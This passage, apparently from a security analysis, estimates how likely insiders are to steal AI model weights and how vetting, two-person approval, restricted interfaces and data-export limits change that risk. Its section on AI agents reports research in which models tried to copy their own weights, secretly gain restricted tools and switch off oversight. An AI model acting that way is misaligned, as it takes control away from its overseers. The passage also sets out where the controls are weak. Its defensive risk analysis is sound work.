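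Prosecutions also leave out nearly all disputes. *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation* (Billington, Stevens and Williams, 2026) reports more than 1,550 trade-secret suits in American federal courts in 2025, about 150 times the yearly number of people in Nowrasteh's group. Snyder and colleagues point out that even suits are a small part of the whole, because many thefts never lead to a dispute and many disputes never reach court.

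Nobody knows how many Americans work with valuable trade secrets. If the number is between 10 and 50 million, and 85% of the suits filed in 2025 each concerned one employee or partner, the yearly rate would be 26 to 132 per million. Counting prosecutions instead would give less than one per million. The choice between suits and prosecutions changes the estimate more than the fivefold uncertainty about the workforce does, although a suit is only an accusation and may name several people.

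### A rate from the AI companies

AI companies offer a better denominator because some of their headcounts are public. The cases and the person-years have to come from the same companies, here OpenAI and Anthropic, so the estimate excludes the cases against Ding of Google and Xuechen Li of xAI.

In 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing to go public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026). The following totals assume that headcount grew linearly between these figures and that OpenAI kept to its plan.

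| Period | Person-years at OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2,200 | 14% |
| 2025 | 5,500 | 35% |
| January to September 2026 | 7,200 | 46% |
| Total | 15,700 | 100% |

Steady percentage growth between the same dates would give about 13,300. A round 15,000 is accurate enough, since the numerator is much less certain.

The numerator is zero if we count only convictions and one, Abdulrahman Alfozan, if we count criminal charges. A second case comes from OpenAI's legal dispute with Apple. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple denies this and says its own review found no supporting evidence, according to *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device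 Files to Personal Accounts* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

In the same dispute, Apple now says that at least 11 more of its former employees kept or used its information when they moved to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Those people had access at Apple, so their cases belong with Apple's person-years. Adding them to the count here would raise it from 2 to 13 based on one company's claim.

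One case in 15,000 person-years is a rate of 67 per million, and two cases are 133 per million. To see how far luck could have moved these figures, we can use the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of cases when the expected number is m. The chance of no case is exp(−m), and the chance of exactly one is m × exp(−m). The upper end of a 95% range is the value of m at which so few cases would have only a 2.5% chance. For one case, this means solving:

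(1 + m) × exp(−m) = 0.025

The upper end is 5.57 expected cases. The lower end is 0.025, the expected number at which there would be a 2.5% chance of one or more cases. Dividing both by 15,000 gives the range for the rate. The last column applies that range to the pool of 240 people over five years.

| Cases counted | Yearly rate per million | 95% range per million | Chance of at least one compromised insider |
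|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (criminal charge) | 67 | 1.7 to 370 | 8% (0.2% to 36%) |
| 2 (charge and civil allegation) | 133 | 16 to 480 | 15% (2% to 44%) |

With one case, the top of the range is 220 times the bottom. With two cases it is 30 times the bottom, and even with ten it would be nearly four times.

The range accounts only for random variation, and the choice of date adds a bias. On 1 October 2026 the public count for these two companies was zero, and two weeks later it was two. An analyst who calculates the rate because a case has just made the news will tend to overestimate it, much as Grimes did by starting from secrets that had come out.

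Undiscovered thefts, by contrast, would make the true rate higher than the rate calculated from known cases. Five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Weak security in those years would have made theft easier and discovery less likely, but the complaints do not show how many thefts there were.

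The accusations also concern recordings and device files, and someone who would take those might not try to take weights. The Cipher Brief's *Trade Secret Theft Trends* reviewed 22 trade-secret cases. In 45% of the thefts, a current employee saved information to a USB drive or laptop or emailed it. Another 27% involved copying documents or carrying them out of the office. Taking terabytes of weights requires more planning, which probably deters some people.

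The last two corrections work in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so leaving the rate near 1 in 10,000 per year seems reasonable. A range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 reflects most of the uncertainty. An analyst who adds this rate to the espionage rate should check that no case is counted in both. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted the investigation of Alfozan. If prosecutors later alleged that a foreign government directed him, his case could move to the espionage count, and the trade-secret rate would then be based on one disputed civil allegation.

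### What zero known thefts of weights allows

No developer is publicly known to have lost the weights of a leading model to its own staff. That is reassuring only if enough people have had access for long enough. If the yearly rate of theft is r and staff have accumulated N person-years of access, the chance of seeing no theft is exp(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is 3.0, so any rate above

3 / N

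would have made a record of zero surprising. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

N has to count only people who could reach the weights. Suppose five leading developers averaged 200 such people each over four years. That is 4,000 person-years, and the rule gives an upper limit of 7.5 in 10,000 per year. The estimate for Los Alamos was 4 to 8 in 10,000, so a record of no thefts is consistent with most of that range. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 person-years, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000. Using all 15,000 person-years at OpenAI and Anthropic would give a limit of 2 in 10,000, but most of those employees could not have stolen the weights.

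The actual rate may be far below this limit, so it is more useful to compare how likely the record would be at each plausible rate. With 4,000 person-years, the chance of no theft is 96% at a rate of 1 in 100,000, 67% at 1 in 10,000 and 9% at 6 in 10,000. The clean record is therefore moderate evidence against a rate like that of Los Alamos, but it hardly distinguishes between the two lower rates.

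Even that conclusion assumes that every compromised insider would commit a theft that became publicly known. Some would fail, wait or lose their nerve, and a successful theft might go unnoticed. If only a quarter of compromised insiders led to a publicly known theft, the upper limit on r would be four times higher, at 3 in 1,000, and the chance of a clean record if r were 6 in 10,000 would rise from 9% to 55%.

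A developer may also discover a theft and not disclose it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for stronger rules on sharing information, following a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face was an outside victim with a reason to speak, but when an employee copies weights, the developer may be the only party that knows.

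The count of zero also depends on treating the unidentified person who leaked LLaMA as an outside researcher. If that person was a Meta employee, the count would be one and the upper end of the 95% range would rise to 5.6/N.

### Whether risk grows with the access pool

If r is constant, an access pool ten times larger produces ten times as many cases. A stronger claim is that each person also becomes more likely to turn as the pool grows. That could happen if a company vets people less carefully when it hires quickly, or if colleagues in a large group know each other less well and are slower to notice that something is wrong. To test this claim, we have to divide the number of cases by the person-years and see whether the result is higher in larger pools.

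The two accusations at OpenAI in October 2026 came after almost four years without one, but they are not evidence that r has risen. Of all the person-years since the start of 2023, 81% fell in 2025 and 2026. At a constant rate, two cases would therefore both date from those two years about two-thirds of the time, and a delay in discovering them would make it even more likely that they appeared in late 2026.

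Trade-secret lawsuits have grown faster than the workforce. Snyder and colleagues found that federal cases doubled between 1988 and 1995 and again by 2004. But a case requires a company to notice a loss and decide to sue, and companies could have become more likely to do either without any change in how often employees steal. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let companies bring these claims directly under federal law, which gave them a new reason to choose federal courts.

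Comparing companies of different sizes is a more direct test. The victims in the ASIS International study ranged from two employees to 431,000, and most had more than 1,000. This doesn't necessarily show that large companies have a higher risk per person, because they also employ a large share of the people who might steal. If half of all employees with access to trade secrets worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees, a constant r would put half of the cases there, and a bare majority would show almost no increase in risk per person.

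Even a clear excess at large companies would have at least three other explanations.

Large companies may detect more of their thefts. They can afford security teams and software that flags unusual downloads, and the ASIS study found that many thefts were discovered because employers monitored computer use. If so, a small company with the same rate of theft would report fewer cases.

Large companies may report more of the theft they detect, because they can pay for a long case and have lawyers who know how to approach the FBI. A small company might only send a warning letter. But a company that fears for its share price could report less.

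Large companies may have more worth stealing. A thief can earn more from a leading manufacturer's designs than from a small supplier's, and prosecutors may prefer cases with large losses. The true rate per person would then be higher at large companies because of what they own. An AI company could not lower its rate by giving fewer people access, except by making fewer people useful to a thief.

To separate better detection from the other explanations, researchers could look only at thefts that outsiders revealed, since those discoveries don't depend on a company's own monitoring. For example, the ASIS study describes a bartender at MasterCard's headquarters who tried to sell confidential papers to Visa, which reported him to the FBI. If large companies merely monitor better, these thefts should be no more common per person-year at large companies than at small ones. Researchers could also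 measure detection directly by planting decoy files and recording how often each company notices that someone has copied them.

To test the reporting explanation, researchers need companies' internal records of confirmed thefts, including those that never reached the police or a court. A regulator could collect these records confidentially. To test the value explanation, researchers would have to compare groups of different sizes with access to equally valuable material, such as the weights of similar models at different developers, or one developer's staff before and after it reduced access. For either comparison, they would need to know how many people had access over time, which developers do not publish.

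A study comparing small and large pools would also need many more cases. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 per year in small pools and twice that in large ones, with equal person-years in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the study would need about 70 cases, which would take nearly half a million person-years to occur. That is more than thirty times the person-years OpenAI and Anthropic together have accumulated since the start of 2023.

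## When people are not independent draws

The podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris opens with a rough calculation by Nevo. If a chief executive lets fifty employees read the weights and is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that all fifty stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of a leak is therefore almost two-thirds. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows fifty people that well.

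His calculation and the formula 1 − exp(−m) both treat the fifty employees as independent draws. Employees who share a recruiter or a grievance are not independent. This dependence changes the chance of at least one compromised insider, and can also change how much a company gains by giving fewer people access.

### A recruiter who can approach only a few people

Recruiting an insider takes time and may expose the recruiter, so even a large intelligence service can approach only some of the people it would like to. If it approaches k people in the access pool and each agrees with chance q, the chance that at least one agrees is:

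1 − (1 − q)^k

If a recruiter approaches ten people and each approach has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. This is the same whether 20 people have access or 2,000. The size of the pool matters only when it is smaller than the number of approaches the recruiter can make. With five people to approach, the chance is 23%.

A recruiter who can manage only ten approaches can still make all ten after a company cuts its pool from 240 people to 24. This undercuts part of the case for small pools, Nevo's argument that fewer people with access means less risk because no hostile organisation can get to everybody.

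The cut does help if the recruiter can't tell who has access. Suppose a company's 2,000 staff include everyone in the pool, and the recruiter approaches ten of the 2,000 at random. With 240 people in the pool, each approach has a 12% chance of reaching one of them, and the overall chance of success is 5.8%. With 24 people it is 0.6%. If the recruiter can see who has access, the chance is 40% for either pool size, so hiding that information lowers the risk even without the cut.

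### A recruiter who can find the right person

At the other extreme, a recruiter might be able to pick out anyone in the pool who would agree. If 1% of people would, a pool of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them, and a pool of 200 has an 87% chance. Risk then grows with the pool just as it does under independence. This risk depends heavily on the recruiter's skill, since a recruiter who approached ten of the 200 at random would find a willing person only about 10% of the time.

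In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, Heuer thought it was difficult for foreign buyers to find an insider to recruit, because they must work in secret to identify one of the very few Americans with a clearance who would betray their country. An American with something to sell can find a buyer more easily. Heuer also thought the buyers' search was getting easier, partly because staff in military research increasingly met foreign counterparts on business. An AI engineer who argues in public about who should control the technology makes the search easier still.

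Most recruiters presumably fall between the two extremes. A recruiter who recognises only a tenth of the willing people would have the same chance of finding a willing person in a pool of 200 (18%) as one who recognises all of them would have in a pool of 20.

### Volunteers and recruits

Many spies need no recruiter. Herbig recorded how almost all of the offenders in her study began:

| How they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
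|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Joined through a friend or relative | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) |
| Joined through a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) |

Before Herbig, Heuer reported that about 75% of the Americans with clearances who had been arrested for espionage over the previous twenty years had either volunteered or followed a close friend who had. Herbig's figure for the period since 1990 is 59% for volunteers alone, or 76% with friends and relatives added. The similar totals are not independent confirmation, because both come from the database that Wood and Wiskoff described in 1992.

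A broader collection of cases supports the same conclusion. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced 14% of roughly 1,100 malicious insiders.

For about three-quarters of known spies, the risk should rise with the number of people who have access, much as the independent formula implies. For the remaining quarter, the risk may depend more on how hard a foreign service tries.

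The known cases probably overstate the share of spies who volunteered. Since 1990, volunteers have most often started by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies they are most likely to approach. A professional intelligence service can steer its recruits away from such mistakes. If investigators caught those recruits only a third as often as other spies, recruits would make up about half of all spies, instead of the quarter seen in known cases.

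The split affects how much a company gains from a smaller pool. At a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 per person, the pool of 240 people has an 11% chance of at least one compromised insider over five years. If all of that risk depends on headcount, cutting the pool to 24 lowers the chance to 1.2%. If a quarter of the risk comes from a foreign service that would make the same effort whatever the size of the pool, the chance falls only to 3.8%. If half of the risk does, it falls only to 6.4%.

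If an intelligence service concentrates its recruiting on a small pool, that pool can also have a much higher rate of compromise than clearance holders in general. One success per decade among 240 people at an AI company would be a yearly rate of about 4 in 10,000, the lower end of the range for Los Alamos.

### Layoffs, crises and shared beliefs

Volunteers are not fully independent of each other either, because one event can make many people more likely to betray their employer. Heuer thought that a serious betrayal normally requires an opportunity, a motive, a way to overcome inhibitions and a trigger. A layoff can affect the last three. He wrote that downsizing and outsourcing weaken loyalty, that people who feel betrayed by an employer find it easier to betray it, and that losing a job can be the trigger.

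Delaney and colleagues name personal grievances and misguided ideology among the reasons an AI company's staff might turn against it. Both can spread through a workforce, for example during a fight over the company's leadership or a military contract. The clearest historical case of a shared belief is the OSS, where Communist ties linked many of the dozen or more Soviet spies, so their decisions to spy were not all independent.

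An analyst can allow for shared causes by multiplying everybody's rate by the same unknown factor, which averages 1 but may turn out higher or lower. A convenient choice for the factor is the gamma distribution, which never goes below zero and whose spread depends on a single number, the shape a. Smaller values of a mean larger swings. With a = 0.5, the factor is below 0.45 half of the time and above 3.8 about one time in twenty. Averaging the chance of no compromised insider over all possible factors and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

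1 − (1 + m/a)^(−a)

In Nevo's example, fifty people at 2% each give m = 1. The chance of a compromised insider is then 42% with a = 0.5, compared with 63% under independence. The first column below uses m = 0.12, the value for the pool of 240.

| Shape of the shared factor | m = 0.12 | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 11.3% | 63% | 99% |
| a = 5 | 11.2% | 60% | 97% |
| a = 1 | 10.7% | 50% | 83% |
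| a = 0.5 | 10.2% | 42% | 70% |

The expected number of compromised people is the same despite the lower percentages, so if more of the possible outcomes have none, the others must have more on average. With m = 1, the chance of five or more compromised people is 0.4% under independence and 4.9% with a = 0.5. A company that relies on one employee to stop another should worry more about the chance of five or more than about the chance of at least one.

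Nobody appears to have measured *a* for the staff of AI companies. For a small pool with a low rate, an analyst can ignore it, since it changes the result by only about one percentage point.

A company can anticipate some shared causes, such as layoffs. If a layoff made everyone in the pool of 240 ten times as likely to turn for a year, the chance of at least one compromised insider that year would rise from 2.4% to 21%. The company knows the layoff date before its staff do, so it can remove access that people no longer need and check the logs more closely during the period of higher risk.

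### Insiders who bring in colleagues

One compromised person may also recruit another. In a chapter published by InformIT, researchers who modelled thefts of intellectual property report that the cases split about evenly between two patterns. An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business, while an "ambitious leader" recruits other insiders for some larger purpose. In Carnegie Mellon University's data on malicious insiders, which is not limited to intellectual property theft, 11.5% of the insiders worked with at least one other.

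When people join in groups, the same number of offenders comes from fewer separate decisions. Eleven of Herbig's 66 recent offenders joined through a friend or relative, which leaves 55 who started separately. If the same proportion held in the pool of 240, and the friend or relative was also in the pool, m would fall from 0.12 to 0.10 and the chance of at least one compromised insider from 11.3% to 9.5%. If every compromised insider belonged to a group of three, the chance would be 3.9%, but the group would be more dangerous than a single insider, especially if one member could approve another's request for access.

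### Candidates who keep applying

An outside party that wants to plant an insider can try again after every rejection. For *People, Process, Personas*, the security company Nisos traced a cell of up to 22 North Korean remote IT workers who sent at least 166,893 job applications in about nine months and received at least 76 offers.

That is one offer for every 2,200 applications. At the same success rate, 100 applications to one company would have a 4.5% chance of producing at least one offer, and 1,000 would have a 37% chance. A thousand is realistic, since IT Brew (2025) reported that SentinelOne, a security company, had linked more than 1,000 applications for its own jobs, under about 360 false identities, to the North Korean scheme.

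AI companies receive these applications too. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at some 5,000 companies. From mid-2023, they saw a marked rise at companies working on AI. They thought the applicants were probably following the job advertisements, with no special interest in AI. At most 10% reached a second interview.

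The volume seems to have grown since. Endorsed, a start-up that screens job candidates, found suspicious patterns in 11% of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States in the third quarter of 2024 and in 47% in the most recent quarter, according to *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026). These patterns don't prove fraud, and Endorsed has a commercial interest in finding them. But some North Korean applicants do get hired, even by employers that ought to be careful. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that a federal agency hired one.

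The applications are not independent draws either. The security company CrowdStrike warned that one operator with live face-swapping software could plausibly interview several times for the same job as different people (Fortune, 2025). Nisos found that the operatives gave one another references, so a first successful hire could make the next one easier. But a company that learns to recognise the pattern can reject hundreds of applicants at once. The risk could therefore be near zero at a careful employer and near certainty at a careless one, even if the average is 37%.

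These operatives mainly want to earn wages for the North Korean regime, and an ordinary remote job seldom comes with access to model weights. If 1,000 applications produced an expected 0.46 hires, and 12% of the company's staff were in the access pool, the chance that a planted worker ended up in the pool would be about 5%. Interviewing in person for sensitive roles should lower that chance further, but applicants can get around it. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments, describes stand-ins who attend interviews and even meet employers face to face. A state seeking the weights would presumably send fewer and better candidates, so the figures for mass applications are a poor guide to how those candidates would fare.

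### Colleagues who notice

Giving more people access also adds people who might notice that something is wrong. If each of c close colleagues independently has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting a compromised insider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^c, which is 49% for three colleagues and 89% for ten. But people in a large team may each assume that somebody else will speak up.

Scott Sagan raised this problem when he argued that more guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Extra guards increase the chance that one of them is working with the attackers, and each guard may leave the work to others, which he called social shirking. In one of his models, each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless.

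Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong these effects were. When he multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, instead of subtracting from it, the collapse disappeared. With a multiplier of 0.95, extra guards did almost no harm. If colleagues each start with a 20% chance of reporting, his two multipliers give the following chances that at least one of them reports.

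| Close colleagues | No shirking | Multiplier of 0.95 | Multiplier of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 37% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 42% |
| 10 | 89% | 74% | 38% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% | 17% |

With the stronger effect, a team of twenty is less likely to report than a team of three. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation cannot supply the missing measurements, but a company could collect some by staging suspicious behaviour and counting the reports.

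Bunn also pointed out that one traitor among twenty guards matters less than one among five, because the others can still win the fight. That does not apply to model weights, because someone copying files doesn't need to outnumber anyone. His warning about hurried hiring, which could raise the rate per person, applies more directly. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear plants expanded their guard forces quickly and checked recruits' backgrounds less thoroughly after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the September 11 attacks.

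Reports about a colleague mostly stop thefts rather than prevent the colleague from becoming compromised, so an analyst should count them among the security controls and not lower r because of them. Reports about a recruiter, however, can end the recruitment campaign before anyone agrees. Suppose that each person approached has a 5% chance of agreeing, that a fifth of those who refuse report the approach, and that the first report ends the campaign. Each approach then has a 5% chance of success and a 19% chance of ending the campaign, and the recruiter's chance of recruiting at least one person in ten approaches falls from 40% to 19%. A recruiter who can start again under a new disguise would have a better chance.

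### AI agents with access

Some workers with access to sensitive systems are now AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should treat AI models in high-stakes work as insider risks. Their memo concerns the US government, which has put models on classified networks.

Pistillo and colleagues reason that an insider risk requires authorised access and harmful actions, and that AI models now meet both conditions. In research settings, models have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, secretly gain access to restricted tools and switch off oversight. They acknowledge that such behaviour in artificial tests does not mean a model will do the same at work. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will operate, monitoring them continuously and limiting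 the damage they could do if both measures fail.

The argument applies at least as strongly to an AI company, whose agents may work close to the weights. Gekker and colleagues' list of the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security includes research into AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure.

An analyst should not simply add the number of running agents to n, because copies of one model share the same weights and training, while engineers have different histories. If the training left a tendency to take the weights in some situation, every copy has it. An outsider who finds a text that turns one copy against its operator can also use it on the rest.

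Copies still differ in their instructions, their tasks and the randomness in their output, so the number of runs has some effect. If h is the chance that the model has the harmful tendency, and u is the chance that any single run then acts on it, the chance that at least one of x runs does so is:

h × [1 − (1 − u)^x]

If the model has a 1% chance of having the shared tendency (h), and each run would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on it (u), the chance that at least one run acts is 0.1% for 100 runs and 1% for 10,000. More runs cannot raise it above 1%. Averaged over whether the model has the tendency, each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of acting, and treating 10,000 runs as independent draws at that rate would give 9.5%. The shared tendency makes trouble less likely but more extensive, because about ten of the 10,000 runs would act if the model had it. It also makes a second copy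 of the same model a poor check on the first.

Each new model is closer to an independent draw. Suppose a company gave twenty successive models access over five years, each with a 1% chance of a harmful tendency that its runs would almost certainly reveal. If the models were fully independent, the chance that at least one had such a tendency would be 18%. The true figure is probably lower, since successive models from one developer share much of their training data and methods. An analyst can add a single model to the estimate for the pool of 240 by combining its 1% with the human risk, as with a cloud company's decision to steal. This raises the five-year chance from 11.3% to 12.2%.

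## How security controls change the answer

A compromised insider still has to get the weights out of the company. Some will fail, and others will lose their nerve or get caught first. Let s be the chance that a compromised person succeeds in stealing the weights. If one person's success tells us nothing about another's, the expected number of thefts is m × s, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − exp(−m × s)

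For the pool of 240 people at a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of compromised insiders over five years, m, is 0.12, and the chance of at least one is 11.3%. The chance of theft is 5.8% if half of compromised insiders would succeed, and 1.2% if one in ten would.

Good controls can make theft unlikely even when somebody in the pool is almost certainly compromised. With 5,000 people at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, m is 25 over five years, but the chance of theft is only 22% if s is 1%, and 2.5% if s is 0.1%.

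Compromised insiders may not succeed or fail independently, because one flaw in the controls could help all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that anyone could use, and that nobody could succeed without it. With m at 0.12, the chance of theft is then 1.1%, almost the same as if each insider separately had a 10% chance of success. With m at 5, it is 9.9%, compared with 39% under independence.

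### Which number each control changes

Vetting lowers r, the rate at which people become compromised. At its third security level, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. At the fourth level, it recommends a program comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US government uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. That would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also list government-standard vetting among the measures for their highest levels. They think companies might need government help with some of those measures.

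Supporting staff can also lower r, especially where a recruiter relies on threats. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators whether they train employees to recognise coercion and whether employees who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. An employee who has already broken a small rule for a recruiter needs to be able to admit it without expecting to lose their job, because otherwise the recruiter's threat to expose them will still work.

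Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these controls lowers r at an AI company. Removing access lowers n instead, and the company can measure that reduction by counting the people it has removed, provided they can't simply request access again.

Monitoring, restricted interfaces, two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data mainly lower s, though some also lower r. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, because knowing this may deter them. An analyst who lowers r to account for deterrence should lower s only for the thefts that monitoring would stop among people it did not deter.

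Halving r, n or s has the same effect on m × s, so the choice among them depends on cost and on how confident the company is that the control works.

### Two-person authorisation

Under two-person authorisation, a sensitive action such as copying the weights needs the approval of a second authorised person. If the rule works perfectly, a thief needs an accomplice, and the relevant figure is the chance that the pool contains at least two compromised people. That is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

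1 − exp(−m) × (1 + m)

If each of 200 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being compromised, the expected number of compromised people over five years, m, is 0.1. The chance of at least one compromised person is 9.5%, and the chance of at least two is 0.5%. Doubling the pool to 400 people roughly doubles the first figure, to 18%, but nearly quadruples the second, to 1.8%, because the chance of at least two is about m²/2 when m is small.

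| Expected number compromised (m) | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.47% | 0.015% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 8.0% |

The rule therefore works best in a pool that is already small, dividing the risk by about 20 when m is 0.1 but only by 2.4 when m is 1. At the fourth level, RAND calls for guards and digital systems that prevent even two people together from physically reaching the machines without further approval. This moves the risk towards the last column.

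Even 0.5% may be too high, since two compromised people may work for different outsiders and never learn about each other, or may have access in different years. A company can also have software choose the approver at random. In the pool of 200, the chance that the chosen colleague is also compromised is only 0.05%, so the overall chance for a single request falls to about 0.005%.

These figures all assume that the two people are compromised independently, which is false if one recruiter controls both. Suppose one compromised insider in ten, roughly the share who had partners in Carnegie Mellon University's data, brings in a colleague who can approve the request. With m at 0.1, this alone gives a 1.0% chance of a working pair, twice the figure for two people who turned separately. This chance also grows in proportion to the size of the pool rather than its square, so shrinking the pool reduces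 the risk less than the table suggests.

An honest approver who doesn't look closely can be as dangerous as a dishonest one. If v is the chance that such an approver lets a compromised insider's request through, the chance of at least one improper approval is:

1 − exp(−m × v)

With m at 0.1, this is 0.5% if v is 5%, 2.0% if v is 20% and 4.9% if v is 50%. If v is above about 5%, careless approval adds more risk than the chance that two people are independently compromised. A company can estimate v by submitting test requests with poor reasons and measuring the share its staff approve.

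Even careful approvers can make the wrong decision, because they judge only the request, and a compromised engineer may have a good reason to need the weights that day. The rule's protection therefore depends on which actions it covers. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every intentional copy of the full weights, and that two people approve each change to sensitive code. At the fourth level, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that more people can see them and object. At the fifth and highest level, nobody works with the system alone.

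### Restricted interfaces

RAND's third level would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. It offers three alternatives, and a company can use different ones for different work.

The most restrictive option gives people access to the weights only through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. A user might send and receive text, while a trusted researcher could train the model further through functions that return the results of a calculation. A more flexible option lets researchers run any code they like on the weights, in a secure environment that limits how much data can leave. The third option is an isolated room, where staff can use the weights freely but no network connection or storage device crosses the boundary. RAND considers the room promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale.

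RAND also suggests limits on the number of people: 100 for running code with limited output, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies. These groups would have different values of s, so the total expected thefts are the sum of each group's expected thefts. As an illustration, if s is 5% for the first group, 20% for the second and 50% for the third, and the groups don't overlap, then a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year gives a 1.2% chance of theft over five years. The chance would be 4.2% if all 170 people had an s of 50%. The 20 people who can make copies contribute as much to the risk as the 50 in the isolated room, and twice as much as the 100 with limited output.

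An analyst who gives people a low s because of a restricted interface should not also leave them out of n.

The contractors who misused their access to Anthropic's models in 2026 took no weights, which is a small piece of evidence that such interfaces work. Monitoring worked less well, as The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

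Restricting who may use a model does not necessarily protect its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic's widely available Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. Fable 5 differs in having broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. An insider who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's, without the classifiers.

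The main obstacle to restricted interfaces is that they would disrupt existing work. RAND notes that many workflows need full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally). A company would have to rebuild those tools or move the work to an isolated room. RAND still thought better interfaces could significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity that divided its experts over the size of the pool.

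### Limits on how much data can leave

Model weights are so large that limiting how fast a system releases data makes copying the whole model slow, even for someone who has got past every other control. This limit does not protect research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

RAND's example gives each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB. For a model of one terabyte (1,000 GB), the time needed to move everything is:

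months = 1,000 / (number of accounts × 1)

A single account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Fifty accounts, RAND's example of a hard cap, would need 20 months if someone controlled them all. The number of accounts therefore matters again, even though each account alone looks harmless.

RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its current size, and preferably even less. A compressed or partial copy may still perform well, and researchers may find ways to shrink models further. The last column below applies the tenfold reduction.

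| Limit | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One account at 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8.3 years |
| 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| 100 accounts at 1 GB a month each | 10 months | 1 month |
| Whole system, 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| Whole system, 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The last two rows don't depend on the number of accounts, so a limit on the whole system is much safer than a quota for each person. RAND suggests a limit of 1% of the model a year for the secure environment where researchers run their own code. Its example of fifty accounts with 1 GB a month each exceeds that limit, since together they could export 60% of a one-terabyte model each year. At the fourth level, RAND wants hardware to enforce a limit on every connection to the machines that hold the weights. It gives 5% a year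 as an example but says that choosing the right threshold needs more research.

The delay also gives monitoring more chances to work. If the company had a 10% chance each month of noticing and stopping an export, a thief who needed 20 months would have a 12% chance of finishing, while one who needed two months would have an 81% chance. A limit that looks safe for the full model may therefore do little to lower s if a thief needs only a tenth of the model.

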